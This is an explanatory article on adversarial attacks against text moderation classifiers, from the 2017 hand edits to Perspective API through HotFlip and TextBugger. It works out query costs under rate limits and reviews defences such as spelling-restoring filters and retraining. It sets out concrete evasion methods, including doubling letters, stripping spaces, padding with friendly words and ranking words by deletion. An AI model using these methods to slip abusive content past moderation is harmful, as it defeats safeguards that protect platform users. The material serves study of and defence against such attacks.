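# Black-Box and White-Box Attacks on Text Moderation Systems, and Why Rate Limits Matter

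## What access an attacker has and how rate limits turn queries into time

Text moderation is the screening of posts, comments and messages for harassment, threats, hate speech and other material that a platform forbids. Much of this screening starts with software. A moderation classifier is a model that gives a text a harm score or a label such as safe or unsafe. The platform uses that score or label to decide whether to publish, block or hold the text. People who want to get a harmful post past the classifier can change its wording or layout until the classifier misjudges it but readers still understand the original meaning. Researchers call the altered version adversarial text.

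The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces evasion attacks on machine learning to work in 1988 and 2004. In 2004, two groups showed that spam filters could be evaded. Those filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message. In 2013, two more groups independently found how to use gradients to attack neural networks. A gradient measures how a small change in each part of the input would change the model's score.

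Computing a gradient requires a copy of the model, which most attackers don't have. They may be able to send texts to a scoring service and see the scores, or they may only be able to post and see what happens. Either way, the service or site usually limits how often they can do this. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends on how much the attacker learns from each attempt and how many attempts they can make per day.

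### From text to score to decision

Old linear filters are a good toy model. Such a classifier stores one weight per word and scores a comment, such as the invented "Your stupid recipe is garbage", by adding up the weights of its words. A word missing from its list adds nothing to the score.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| your | 0.05 |
| stupid | 0.45 |
| recipe | 0.02 |
| is | 0.00 |
| garbage | 0.32 |
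| Score of the comment | 0.84 |

Modern classifiers are neural networks, in which a word's contribution depends on its neighbours, so "garbage" should count for less in front of "truck". Their output still looks much like that of older classifiers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, the company's service returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and a true-or-false field called "flagged". In *Trust and safety*, AWS's guide to a similar service, the sample sentence "You are so obtuse" scores 0.92 as an insult and 0.72 for toxicity overall.

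A moderation system needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The recipe comment stays off the page at a threshold of 0.5 but appears at 0.9. AWS lets its customers choose the threshold. A low threshold catches more abuse but also more innocent posts, so two sites with the same classifier can reasonably treat the same comment differently.

Many platforms then add human reviewers. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered pipeline in which an automated moderator sorts everything first and may pass low-confidence cases to a human. The team behind Perspective API, Google's free comment-scoring service, recommends using it to support human moderators, never to replace them. OpenAI similarly advises sites in its guide to treat scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic blocking decisions.

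The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation for a commenting system called Talk, gives an example. Talk gets a score for each comment from Perspective and compares it with a threshold, 0.8 by default. If the score exceeds the threshold, Talk warns the commenter and lets them edit the comment. If the edited comment still scores above the threshold, Talk withholds it and queues it for a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

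Human review hinders an attacker in two ways. A swapped word that fools a classifier will rarely fool a person, so the attacker has to avoid the range of scores that sends a text to a reviewer. Moderators may also disagree about the same text, which makes it harder for the attacker to work out what the classifier did.

### What the attacker learns at each level

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker wants the recipe comment published with the insult intact.

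An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. For the toy classifier, the gradient for each word is its weight, so the attacker reads the table, picks "stupid" as the word to change, and looks for a synonym that isn't listed. Replacing it with "daft" lowers the score to 0.39. Gradients also rank the possible edits on a neural network, but only approximately. The attacker does all of this on their own machine and uses no queries, where a query is one text evaluated by the target model. The weights don't include the site's threshold, so a careful attacker who doesn't know it would push the score well below any likely threshold.

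NIST's general definition of "white-box" includes knowledge of the training data, so under it someone who downloads a model's weights without that data would count as a "gray-box" attacker. NIST's passage on white-box evasion requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. That definition is more useful here because computing a gradient doesn't require the training data.

Everyone else has black-box access: they can send inputs and see outputs. Their best case is score feedback, where the output includes a number. The attacker sends the full comment and then five versions, each with a different word removed. The scores come back as 0.84, 0.79, 0.39, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.52. Subtracting each of the last five from the first rebuilds the whole table, which the white-box attacker had without sending any queries. A seventh query confirms that "daft" works. Measuring a comment of n words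 this way takes n + 1 queries. Against a neural network, the subtraction gives only an estimate because words interact, and each candidate replacement takes another query, so real totals are higher.

With label-only feedback, the attacker sees the decision but not the score. The same six texts now return blocked, blocked, published, blocked, blocked, blocked, which still singles out "stupid". But the attacker can't distinguish "garbage", whose removal brought the score almost to the threshold, from "is", whose removal did nothing.

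If the site lowers its threshold to 0.3, it blocks all six texts, and the attacker learns only that no single deletion is enough. The attacker then tries deleting two words at a time. Of the ten possible pairs, only "stupid" and "garbage" brings the score under 0.3. Finding that pair takes up to sixteen queries in total, whereas an attacker who could see scores would have known it after six. For a twenty-word comment, the same blind search takes up to 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 queries, compared with 21 with scores. Clever attackers need fewer queries than blind search does, but if they see only labels, most of the answers they get are still identical.

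With even less access, an attacker has no contact with the target before the real post. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, call this "no interactive access" and give the example of a malware author who can't test the victim's detector. Our commenter could guess that "stupid" is risky, or could find a wording that gets past a classifier they do have and hope it also gets past the target. Researchers call that other classifier a surrogate model, and they call the success of its adversarial text on the real target transfer. If the target's list gives "daft" a weight of 0.40, the comment scores 0.79, the site blocks it, and the attacker learns that the wording fails only after posting it.

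Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks and found that researchers had neglected some kinds of feedback, including the case where the service returns scores for only its top few classes. They built an improved attack for that case, but it still did worse than existing attacks that used only labels. In principle, more access never hurts, since an attacker who has scores can ignore them. A published query count therefore reflects how much work researchers have put into a setting as well as how hard the setting is.

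### How much the missing numbers cost

The standard early measurement comes from image classifiers. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, argued that real services give attackers less access than the usual black-box assumption of full output on unlimited inputs. They defined three more restricted settings. A query-limited attacker sees a probability for every class but has a query budget, which is the most queries they can or will make. A partial-information attacker sees scores for only the top few classes. A label-only attacker sees the top labels in order without scores or, in the strictest version, only one label.

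They then attacked the same classifier, the InceptionV3 network, in each setting. Each attack had to make it label a picture as a different, randomly chosen class without changing any pixel by more than a small amount. For the second and third settings, they tested the strictest version, in which the attacker sees only one class at a time.

| Attacker | Sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
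| Query-limited | probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | top class | 90% | 2.7 million |

It helps to see where those queries go. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the outside:

gradient ≈ (1 / σn) × Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

Here x is the current picture, each δᵢ is a pattern of random noise, σ sets how strong the noise is, n is the number of noisy copies, and F is the score of the class the attacker wants. Noise patterns whose copies score higher get more weight in the estimate. The team used fifty copies, so each step of the attack took fifty queries, and the median of 11,550 queries is 231 steps.

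A label-only attacker has no F to put in the formula, so Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute. They added fresh noise to the picture fifty times and used the fraction of noisy copies that kept the wanted label as the score. This works because a picture that keeps its label under most of the noise is well inside that class. Each score takes fifty queries, so one gradient takes 50 × 50 = 2,500. The label-only attack's median query count is about 54 times that of the partial-information attack, and the fifty noisy copies seem to account for nearly all of the difference.

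These totals do not transfer to text moderation, because the attacker in this experiment had to push a picture made of 268,203 numbers into one particular wrong class, while a comment has a few dozen words and only has to stop looking harmful. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment on spam in which the attacker had 55 numerical features to work with and saw a confidence score after each query. In one setting against a small neural network, the paper's method needed 16 queries where random search needed more than 400. The test favored the attacker, since the attack altered the numbers that describe an email and nobody had to write an email to match them. As in the 2018 result, an attacker on a text system who cannot see the score should need more queries to make up for the missing information.

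Ilyas and colleagues also considered what the queries cost. Clarifai, a company with an image-moderation service, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per picture. On free services, the attacker's main constraint is time.

### A scoring service and a posting form

An attacker may be able to reach the same classifier by two routes that differ greatly in what they reveal and how fast they allow queries.

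The first is a public scoring service. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, a developer obtains a key, sends a comment and gets back a toxicity score, which is 0.9 out of 1.0 in the example. Nobody publishes or reads the comment. OpenAI's service works the same way and gives scores to many decimal places, such as a violence score of 0.8599265510337075 in one sample response, so an attacker can see the effect of an edit far too small to change any decision.

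The second route is a platform's posting form. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker with an ordinary account and no inside knowledge, who sees moderation outcomes and, if the platform shows them, confidence scores. Platforms usually don't show scores, so the attacker learns only whether the post stayed up. Every query is also a real submission. Suya and colleagues made this point about spam in 2017. Testing a spam filter means sending an actual email and possibly losing the account that sent it, so failed attempts can carry penalties as well as delay.

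Some comment forms give users more feedback. Talk warns commenters before their comments are posted, and Discourse, a maker of forum software, has a plugin that asks users whether they are sure about a potentially toxic post before they submit it. Sites add these prompts to make people reconsider, but an attacker can also use them to learn how the system labels a text without publishing it.

Talk relies on Perspective, so an attacker targeting a Talk site could in principle do all their testing on Perspective, at the rate it allows and with scores, then submit to the site once. The site's own posting limit would then hardly matter. This can still fail if the site has changed its threshold from the default. A platform may also run a customised or newer version of a public model, in which case test results carry over only as far as the two versions behave alike. If a platform's classifier has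 no public API, the attacker has to test through the posting form or on a surrogate model.

### The time formula

A request is one call to a service, and it can carry several queries. AWS accepts up to ten texts in one request and returns a toxicity score for each, and OpenAI's *Create moderation*, a reference page, lists an array of texts as a valid input. Anyone who counts requests when they mean queries can be out by a factor of ten. With that in mind, the time an attack needs is

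time = Q / (r × b × a)

where Q is the number of queries, r the requests that one account may make per unit of time, b the number of texts per request, and a the number of accounts.

If an attack needs 1,000 queries, a single account can finish it in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, against a scoring service that allows one single-text request per second. Through a posting form that allows ten posts a day, the same attack on the same classifier takes 100 days, roughly 8,600 times as long. If the scoring service accepts ten texts per request, the 17 minutes drop to 100 seconds.

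The formula gives the fastest possible pace, because it assumes the queries are independent. The attacker can send the six test versions of the recipe comment in one request, because all six are known in advance, but has to see the answers before writing the seventh. If every query in an attack depends on the previous answer, a larger b doesn't speed it up, and extra accounts don't help much unless the rate limit is what is slowing it down.

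A daily cap also doesn't delay an attacker who stays under it. Even under the strictest of these limits, ten posts a day, an attacker can use all ten in the first few minutes, which is enough to complete an attack that needs ten queries.

### Kinds of limit, and what they are for

A rate limit caps the number of requests, texts or posts an account can send in a given time, and services often apply several at once. OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, the page for the company's current moderation model, lists three for free users: 250 requests a minute, 5,000 requests a day, and 10,000 tokens a minute. (Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a model processes.) The tightest cap determines how fast an attacker can go, and it varies with the attack. With very short texts, the attacker reaches the request cap first, and 1,000 queries take four minutes. When texts average more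 than 40 tokens, the attacker reaches the token cap first. A 200-token post can go through only 50 times a minute, so 1,000 queries take 20 minutes, even if the attacker puts several texts in each request.

A token cap works much like a cap on texts. If a service counts texts or tokens, b doesn't matter, but if it counts only requests, people can test texts faster by filling each request. A higher tier also isn't always faster. OpenAI's first paid tier doubles the requests allowed per minute and per day but keeps the 10,000-token limit, so anyone testing posts of ordinary length still can't test more of them per minute.

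A cap per second or per minute stops bursts, but a patient attacker can wait it out, whereas a daily cap limits the whole campaign. Google Cloud's Natural Language service, which analyses text, allows 600 requests a minute and 800,000 a day. A customer sending requests at full speed would take 22 hours to reach the daily cap, so it adds very little to the per-minute one. By contrast, OpenAI's free users can use up their daily allowance in 20 minutes.

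Posting forms are far slower. X, the social network, allows unverified accounts 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, and spreads the allowance over smaller half-hourly limits. The figure had been 2,400 posts a day for everyone until about May 2026, according to heise online's *X*, a news report from that month. For one account with one text per request or post, the formula gives these times:

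| Limit | 1,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 600 requests a minute (Google Cloud) | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 250 a minute and 5,000 a day (OpenAI, free, short texts) | 4 minutes | 20 days |
| One request a second | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 2,400 posts a day (X, old limit) | 10 hours | 42 days |
| 50 posts a day (X, unverified accounts) | 20 days | 5.5 years |
| Ten posts a day | 100 days | 27 years |

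X's stated reasons for that cut are strain on its systems and reliability, not stopping people from probing a classifier. Google Cloud cites fairness and the danger of overload for its limits. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives "fair and reliable access" as the purpose of the limits on the moderation model. OpenAI's general guide, *Rate limits*, gives three reasons. The first is abuse, by which it means someone flooding the service with requests to overload it. The other two are fair access and the total load on the company's servers.

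Rate limits slow attackers mostly as a by-product of sharing out capacity. OpenAI raises a customer's limits automatically as the customer spends more, and the Perspective team would raise a quota for people who submitted a request. Both rules suit that purpose, but they would be odd choices for slowing an attacker. A cap on volume treats a busy forum that checks a thousand different comments the same as one person who checks a thousand versions of the same comment. A limit meant to stop that person would have to measure how similar the texts are.

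Some limits are meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI advises developers who build on its services to cap what each user can do in a day, week or month, and to consider a hard stop or manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap. How well such a cap works depends on what counts as one user. OpenAI applies its own limits to organisations and projects, so ten colleagues on one project share one allowance. Google Cloud also counts by project, and use in one project doesn't draw on another's quota. Google Cloud's *Capping API usage* explains that where a service has a per-user limit, the system identifies users by login, or by internet address if there is no login. Google calls the address method unreliable against abuse because people can change their address. Each of these rules affects *a* in the formula. If a site allows ten posts a day per account and lets one person open ten accounts, the hundred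 days fall to ten.

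## Perspective API: hand-made edits against a public toxicity score

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in February 2017. News publishers including The New York Times and Spain's El País adopted it, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). To train the model, Jigsaw and Google collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". They also put up a demo website where anyone could type a phrase and immediately see its toxicity score. By the end of February, four researchers at the University of Washington had used it to show how easily a person could lower a phrase's score by editing it by hand.

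### Nine phrases and four kinds of edit

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) edited nine sample phrases from the Perspective website about climate change, Brexit and the US election. They could see only the toxicity score, not the model or its training data. In each phrase they changed only the offensive words, by putting a full stop inside the word, putting spaces between all its letters, doubling one letter or swapping two. The phrases scored between 79% and 91% before the edits and between 2% and 20% after them.

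The paper's first example is a comment about climate change that calls anyone who disagrees an idiot. Doubling one letter in "idiot" lowered the comment's toxicity score from 84% to 20%. The team chose its edits to show a variety of errors and didn't search for the lowest score, so a more persistent attacker might have lowered the scores further.

A second test helps explain why such small changes worked. The team added "not" to the same phrases, turning the insults into denials. "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" scored 91%, and the version with "not stupid" still scored 84%. Perspective's scores depended mostly on whether certain words were present, much like those of the toy classifier with its list of weights, so disguising one of those words removed most of the score. Not every disguise worked. Most misspelled or random words scored 34% on their own, and Perspective was fairly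 robust to random changes to offensive words, so an attacker had to try several edits and check each one.

### Why a visible score helps

As with the recipe comment, an attacker can see partial progress in a score but not in a label. If disguising one of two insults lowers the score from 90% to 75%, the attacker knows the edit helped, even though a site with a threshold of 50% would still block the text.

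With scores, the attacker can choose the edit for each word separately, so *k* words with *m* possible edits each take at most *k* × *m* tries. With labels alone, the attacker may have to try every combination, or *m* to the power *k*, if the decision changes only once every insult is disguised. One of the nine phrases had three altered words. With four possible edits per word, it would take at most 12 tries with scores and up to 64 without.

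Hosseini and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of 61 queries. They altered 13 words across the nine phrases, so four tries per word makes 52 queries, and scoring the unaltered phrases adds nine. The true number could be lower, because the first edit will sometimes work, or higher, because the attacker also has to choose where to put the full stop or which letter to double.

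An attacker needs fewer tries over time because edits can be reused. Hosseini and colleagues found that an edit that lowered the score of one phrase also lowered the score of other phrases containing the same word. The 13 altered words include only eight different words, counting singular and plural as one, so an attacker who kept a list would need 32 tries instead of 52. The team pointed out that such a list could eventually cover every offensive word. The attacker could then write a new comment, look up the disguises and post it without testing anything.

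A site that withholds feedback, such as warnings, to hinder attackers also loses its effect on honest commenters. In 2021 Jigsaw reported a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy in which 40 percent of users changed their comment after a warning.

### The same edits in 2018

About a year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), at Aalto University in Finland and the University of Padua, repeated the test with the same nine phrases and edits in *All You Need is "Love"*. They then tried their own attack, which removed all the spaces from each phrase and added one friendly word.

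| Version of the nine phrases | Average score, February 2017 | Average score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| With the 2017 edits | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Spaces removed, friendly word added | not tested | 0.34 |

The climate comment with the doubled letter now scored 0.94, up from 0.20. *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"* (2018), a news release about the study from the Finnish research institute HIIT, slightly overstated the improvement when it concluded that Perspective had become resilient to simple typos. Six of the nine altered phrases still scored below 0.8, the default threshold in the Talk commenting system, while all nine unaltered phrases scored above it. At a threshold of 0.5, however, only one altered phrase would have got through.

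The new attack brought every phrase below 0.40, the threshold below which Perspective described a comment as unlikely to be considered toxic. Eight of the nine scored between 0.35 and 0.37, close to the 0.34 that random words had received in 2017. Perspective may have been treating the run-together text as one long unknown word.

Gröndahl and colleagues had developed this attack on seven hate speech detectors from earlier research. Five processed text as words and two as short runs of characters. The team wrote programs to alter text in six ways: swapping letters inside words, replacing letters with numbers, splitting words, removing all spaces, adding 10 to 50 common English words, and adding words typical of harmless posts in the training data. They measured the results with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful texts a detector catches with the share of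 texts it flags that are hateful.

Removing the spaces lowered all five word-based detectors to 0.01 or below. The character-based detectors fell from 0.75 to about 0.55, since most runs of letters survive when the spaces go. Adding words instead lowered the character-based detectors more, to between 0.47 and 0.50. Such a classifier weighs the whole text, so enough harmless material can outweigh an insult that readers still see. The attacker barely needed to know the training data, because common English words lowered the character-based detectors almost as much as words taken from it.

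None of the six alterations uses feedback. A program applies a fixed rule once and the attacker posts the result, which Suya and colleagues call no interactive access. A rate limit doesn't help here, because the attacker isn't using repeated queries to search for an edit that works. If the site blocks the text, though, the attacker can't use the rule to work out what to try next.

The team also tested retraining the detectors on altered examples as a defence. This worked well against numbers in place of letters. One word-based detector had dropped from 0.76 to 0.09 under that attack and recovered to 0.77. Retraining did almost nothing to help word-based detectors with text without spaces, because each run-together comment is treated as a single word absent from the training data. For character-based detectors, deleting all spaces from both the training data and the incoming text made spacing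 tricks ineffective and lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

### Restoring the spelling before scoring

A site that can't retrain the classifier can still clean up the text before classifying it. Hosseini and colleagues suggested a spell checker but warned that it might cause more false alarms. When the Aalto team tried one against swapped letters, it raised one detector's score from 0.40 to 0.67, close to the 0.70 it had before the letters were swapped. Another detector's score rose only from 0.23 to 0.43, compared with 0.69 originally.

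In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano (2018) built a more specialised filter for Perspective. It searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of offensive terms, allowing for lookalike characters, stray punctuation and repeated letters. It replaces any match with the plain spelling and sends the corrected comment to Perspective.

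They took 24 comments from Perspective's website and generated 1,000 disguised variants of each at a moderate level of corruption and 1,000 at a severe level. Without the filter, the average score fell to around 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments at the moderate level and for 22 at the severe level. With the filter, the average came within 0.03 of the original score for all but three comments at the moderate level and all but four at the severe level. The largest remaining drop was 0.26. Processing took about twice as long.

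These results show that the filter can undo a disguise when it knows the word underneath. They are much weaker evidence of how it would do on a real site, because its list was built from the same 24 comments, by scoring each word separately and keeping those above 50%. An insult missing from the list would go through uncorrected. The paper also leaves swapped letters for future work, although Hosseini and colleagues had already used a swap to lower one phrase's score from 89% to 17%. And a filter that only repairs spelling can't counter harmless words added at the end of a comment.

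### Free keys and a quota

Perspective was free, and a key was easy to get. In Google's tutorial, the developer requests access, receives a confirmation email within an hour and creates a key. However, in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of the service's use in research, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note that Jigsaw's criteria for accepting applications remained opaque.

By default, a new project could send one query per second, according to *Perspective API*, an entry in a third-party directory. Developers who needed more could ask the Perspective team to raise the limit.

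This quota hardly affected manual attacks. The 61 queries estimated above would take about a minute at full speed. A person who needs ten seconds to type each edit would take ten minutes and never reach the limit. Building a list of disguises for 1,000 offensive words, with four tries each, would take 4,000 queries, or 67 minutes. Through a posting form that allows ten posts a day, the same list would take 400 days, and longer without scores to guide the edits.

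The quota mattered more to researchers. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano scored 48,000 variants with and without their filter, so they needed about 96,000 scores. At one query per second, that takes almost 27 hours, which is a good reason to request a higher quota.

A lower quota would have disrupted publishers long before it stopped anyone from testing a few dozen edits. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, or nearly 5,800 a second. An attack of 61 queries is about one eight-millionth of that daily traffic, too little to stand out.

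Hosseini and colleagues proposed a different limit, temporarily blocking a user after several failed attempts. This could work well on a posting form. If a site blocked an account for a day after every third failure, 52 failed tries would take more than two weeks. But someone who had already tested their edits on the demonstration website would be able to post the finished text without any failed attempts on the site.

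### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw kept changing the model, so an attacker's stored disguises could stop working. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano saw the scores of their unaltered comments rise between February and September 2017. The rescoring by Gröndahl and colleagues shows that a person who saved the doubled letter from the climate comment in 2017 and used it in 2018 would have posted a text that scored 0.94.

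Retraining could also help an attacker. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of test sentences, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 sentences moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic sentences by 49%. A site that kept the same threshold could have become more permissive, and a disguise that had once failed might have started to work. Either way, the attacker would have to retest the saved edits, but testing a thousand of them takes only 17 minutes at one query per second.

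The damage to outside research is harder to repair. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a changelog and gave users no way to request an earlier version. It announced updates only in a group, and said it could not announce all of them there. When the 2017 edits stopped working, nobody outside Jigsaw could tell whether the company had trained the model on those particular misspellings or had made it better at reading misspelled words in general. Only the second would be a real defence, because an attacker could get around the first by switching to a different letter. Researchers could rerun the test on the new model but couldn't try other edits on the old one.

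Evaluations of other systems had the same problem. The rescoring by Pozzobon and colleagues also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a benchmark that used Perspective to judge their output. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested Perspective on a new adversarial benchmark after a 2022 update and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. By then attackers no longer had to edit text by hand, since programs could alter texts to fool other classifiers, and some of those texts also fooled Perspective.

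Jigsaw will close Perspective API on December 31, 2026. The company explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for this kind of standalone tool has fallen. It stopped taking requests for access and larger quotas in February 2026, so for most of the final year only people who already had a key could use the API. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service.

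When Perspective closes, attackers will lose a free way to test their edits, and researchers will no longer be able to check published results against the model. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts and have asked Jigsaw to publish the models. The released scores cover only those texts, so testing a new misspelling would still require the model.

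## HotFlip and TextBugger: attacks on toxicity classifiers with and without gradients

For the 2017 edits to Perspective's sample phrases, a person had to guess which word to disguise and how. Researchers soon wrote programs, including HotFlip and TextBugger, that make both choices automatically. HotFlip needs the model's weights. TextBugger has one version that uses gradients and another that uses only the scores a service returns. Together, the two programs give a good idea of how much gradients help an attacker.

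### How HotFlip ranks every replacement

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a neural network that reads text one character at a time. The attack uses the gradient to choose a "flip", which is a swap of one character for another.

A neural network first turns each token (here, a single character) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The current token has the vector e_a, and its possible replacement has the vector e_b. The attacker also needs the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. For a toxic comment, the loss rises as the output moves from "toxic" towards "harmless", so the attacker wants to increase the loss.

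Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at position i in the text. Each entry of gᵢ gives the rate at which the loss rises as the matching number in the input grows. Swapping a for b changes the input at that position by e_b − e_a. If the loss kept rising at the same rate throughout the swap, the total change would be

change in loss ≈ gᵢ · (e_b − e_a)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Mathematicians call this a first-order estimate because it uses only the slope of the loss and ignores how the slope itself changes.

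HotFlip represents each character as a vector with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the represented character is 1 and the rest are 0. The estimated change in loss from replacing character a with character b is then the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a. Suppose the alphabet has only three characters, p, q and r, the text has p at some position, and the gradient there is (0.2, 1.1, −0.4). Changing p to q should raise the loss by 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and changing p to r should lower it by 0.6, so the attacker picks q.

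The gradient gᵢ doesn't depend on the replacement character b, so the attacker can use it for every replacement at position i. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients at all positions. A 150-character comment with an alphabet of 96 has 150 × 95 = 14,250 possible flips, and after those two passes, scoring each one takes one subtraction. An attacker without gradients who tried every flip would need 14,250 queries to choose a single character, or about four hours at one query per second.

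Most texts need more than one flip. HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each flip because one flip can change the effect of the next. It also uses beam search, which keeps several promising versions of the text at each step instead of only the best one. With ten versions and five flips, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with about 700,000 forward passes to test every flip directly.

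### Where the estimate errs

The estimate is exact for the toy classifier that scored the recipe comment, because that classifier only adds up weights. In a neural network, the slope changes between the original letter and its replacement, and an attacker can't swap a fraction of a letter to stay where the estimate is accurate. The flip with the best estimate may therefore change the score less than one ranked lower.

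In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) tested a modified HotFlip, called HotFlip+, on a toxicity classifier. HotFlip+ uses the gradient to discard unpromising flips, then runs the model on many of the rest to measure their actual effect. It needed an average of 3.2 flips to get a toxic sentence past the classifier, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of ten. Each attack took almost three times as long, but an attacker who has the model needs only more computing time.

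Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on news stories, and it made the classifier assign the wrong topic to 98% of them. Human readers classified 85.7% of the altered stories correctly, compared with 87.5% of the originals. Replacing whole words was much harder. On film reviews, the team required each new word to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. White-box access reduces the computation needed to search for replacements, but it doesn't help when no suitable synonym exists.

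### TextBugger with and without gradients

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) first finds the important words, then chooses how to alter them. The white-box version uses the gradient only for the first step, where it computes how strongly each word affects the model's confidence in the correct label and ranks the words by that effect.

The black-box version finds the important words by deletion, as in the recipe example. For longer texts, it first scores each sentence separately and drops those the classifier doesn't label toxic, to save queries.

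From there the two versions work the same way. Starting with the most important word, the program creates up to five variants of the text by inserting a space inside the word, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike or neighbouring character, or replacing the word with a related one. It runs the classifier on each variant and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. It repeats this with the next word until the label changes or the text has drifted too far from its original meaning. So even with gradients, TextBugger tests its replacements by running the model, whereas HotFlip estimates their effects.

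### Counting the queries

For a one-sentence comment of 30 words in which the attacker has to alter four, the black-box version uses these queries:

| Step | Queries |
|---|---|
| Score the original text | 1 |
| Delete each word in turn | 30 |
| Try five versions of each of four words | 20 |
| Total | 51 |

This total is slightly high for most comments because TextBugger inserts spaces only into words of fewer than six letters and swaps letters only in words of more than four, so only a five-letter word gets all five versions. If none of the four words has five letters, the total is 47. Splitting the comment into three sentences would add three queries to score them, but could save more than three by ruling out a sentence.

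At one query per second, the attack takes 51 seconds. If the service accepts ten texts per request, the attacker needs eight requests. The first 31 texts take four, and each of the four altered words takes one more.

If a posting form allowed 50 posts a day, the same 51 queries would take until the second day, but the larger obstacle is that the form doesn't return a score. If the comment needs four altered words before the site will publish it, the site blocks all 30 deletions, and the attacker can't use them to rank the words.

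### Results on local models and services

For their toxicity experiments, Li and colleagues used Wikipedia comments from a public competition, which averaged 55 words each. For the white-box tests, they trained a logistic regression model, which is a linear classifier, and two neural networks. For the black-box tests, they attacked five systems using only the systems' outputs. Two of these, IBM's service and Facebook's fastText software, had to be trained first, and the team used the same comments to do so.

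| Classifier | Access | Success rate | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | white-box | 92.3% | 10.3% |
| Convolutional network | white-box | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| LSTM network | white-box | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| Perspective | black-box | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | black-box | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| fastText | black-box | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | black-box | 82.1% | 4.0% |
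| Aylien | black-box | 68.4% | 32.0% |

Altering random words in the white-box tests succeeded less than 2% of the time, so success depends mostly on which words are altered. In a user study of these comments and film reviews, people gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones.

The paper reports times instead of query counts. Attacks on Perspective took an average of 103 seconds per comment. By the count above, a 55-word comment with three altered words needs about 71 queries, which would take a little over a minute at one query per second.

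In the table, the white-box attacks, which use gradients, succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for the black-box attacks. But the two kinds of attack had different targets, and the commercial models may have been harder to fool. Measuring what the gradient adds would require running both attacks on the same model.

### What the gradient saves

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, made that comparison, though on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They kept the permitted word replacements fixed and changed only the way the attack ordered the words. These are their results for BERT, a widely used language model, on Yelp reviews, with replacements from two different dictionaries:

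| Order of words | WordNet: success | WordNet: queries | HowNet: success | HowNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 77.6% | 189 |
| By deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Random | 53.9% | 118 | 72.3% | 279 |

Using the gradient reduced the number of queries, mostly because the attack didn't have to delete every word to rank them, but it never raised the success rate in these tests. With HowNet, ranking words by deletion did much better. The gradient only estimates the effect of removing a word, which deletion measures directly, so this may be the same weakness that HotFlip+ is meant to fix.

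In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) built ToxicTrap, a family of attacks on toxicity classifiers, and compared several ways of ranking words, including by gradient. They recommend replacing each word with an "unknown word" placeholder and measuring how the score changes, which is nearly the same as deleting the word and requires no gradients. Their attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time against classifiers that assign several labels at once.

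An attacker who can see scores but not gradients needs roughly one extra query per word. At one query per second, the average attack with WordNet would take about four minutes without gradients, instead of a minute and a half with them. A rate limit of one query per second would therefore not seriously hinder either attacker.

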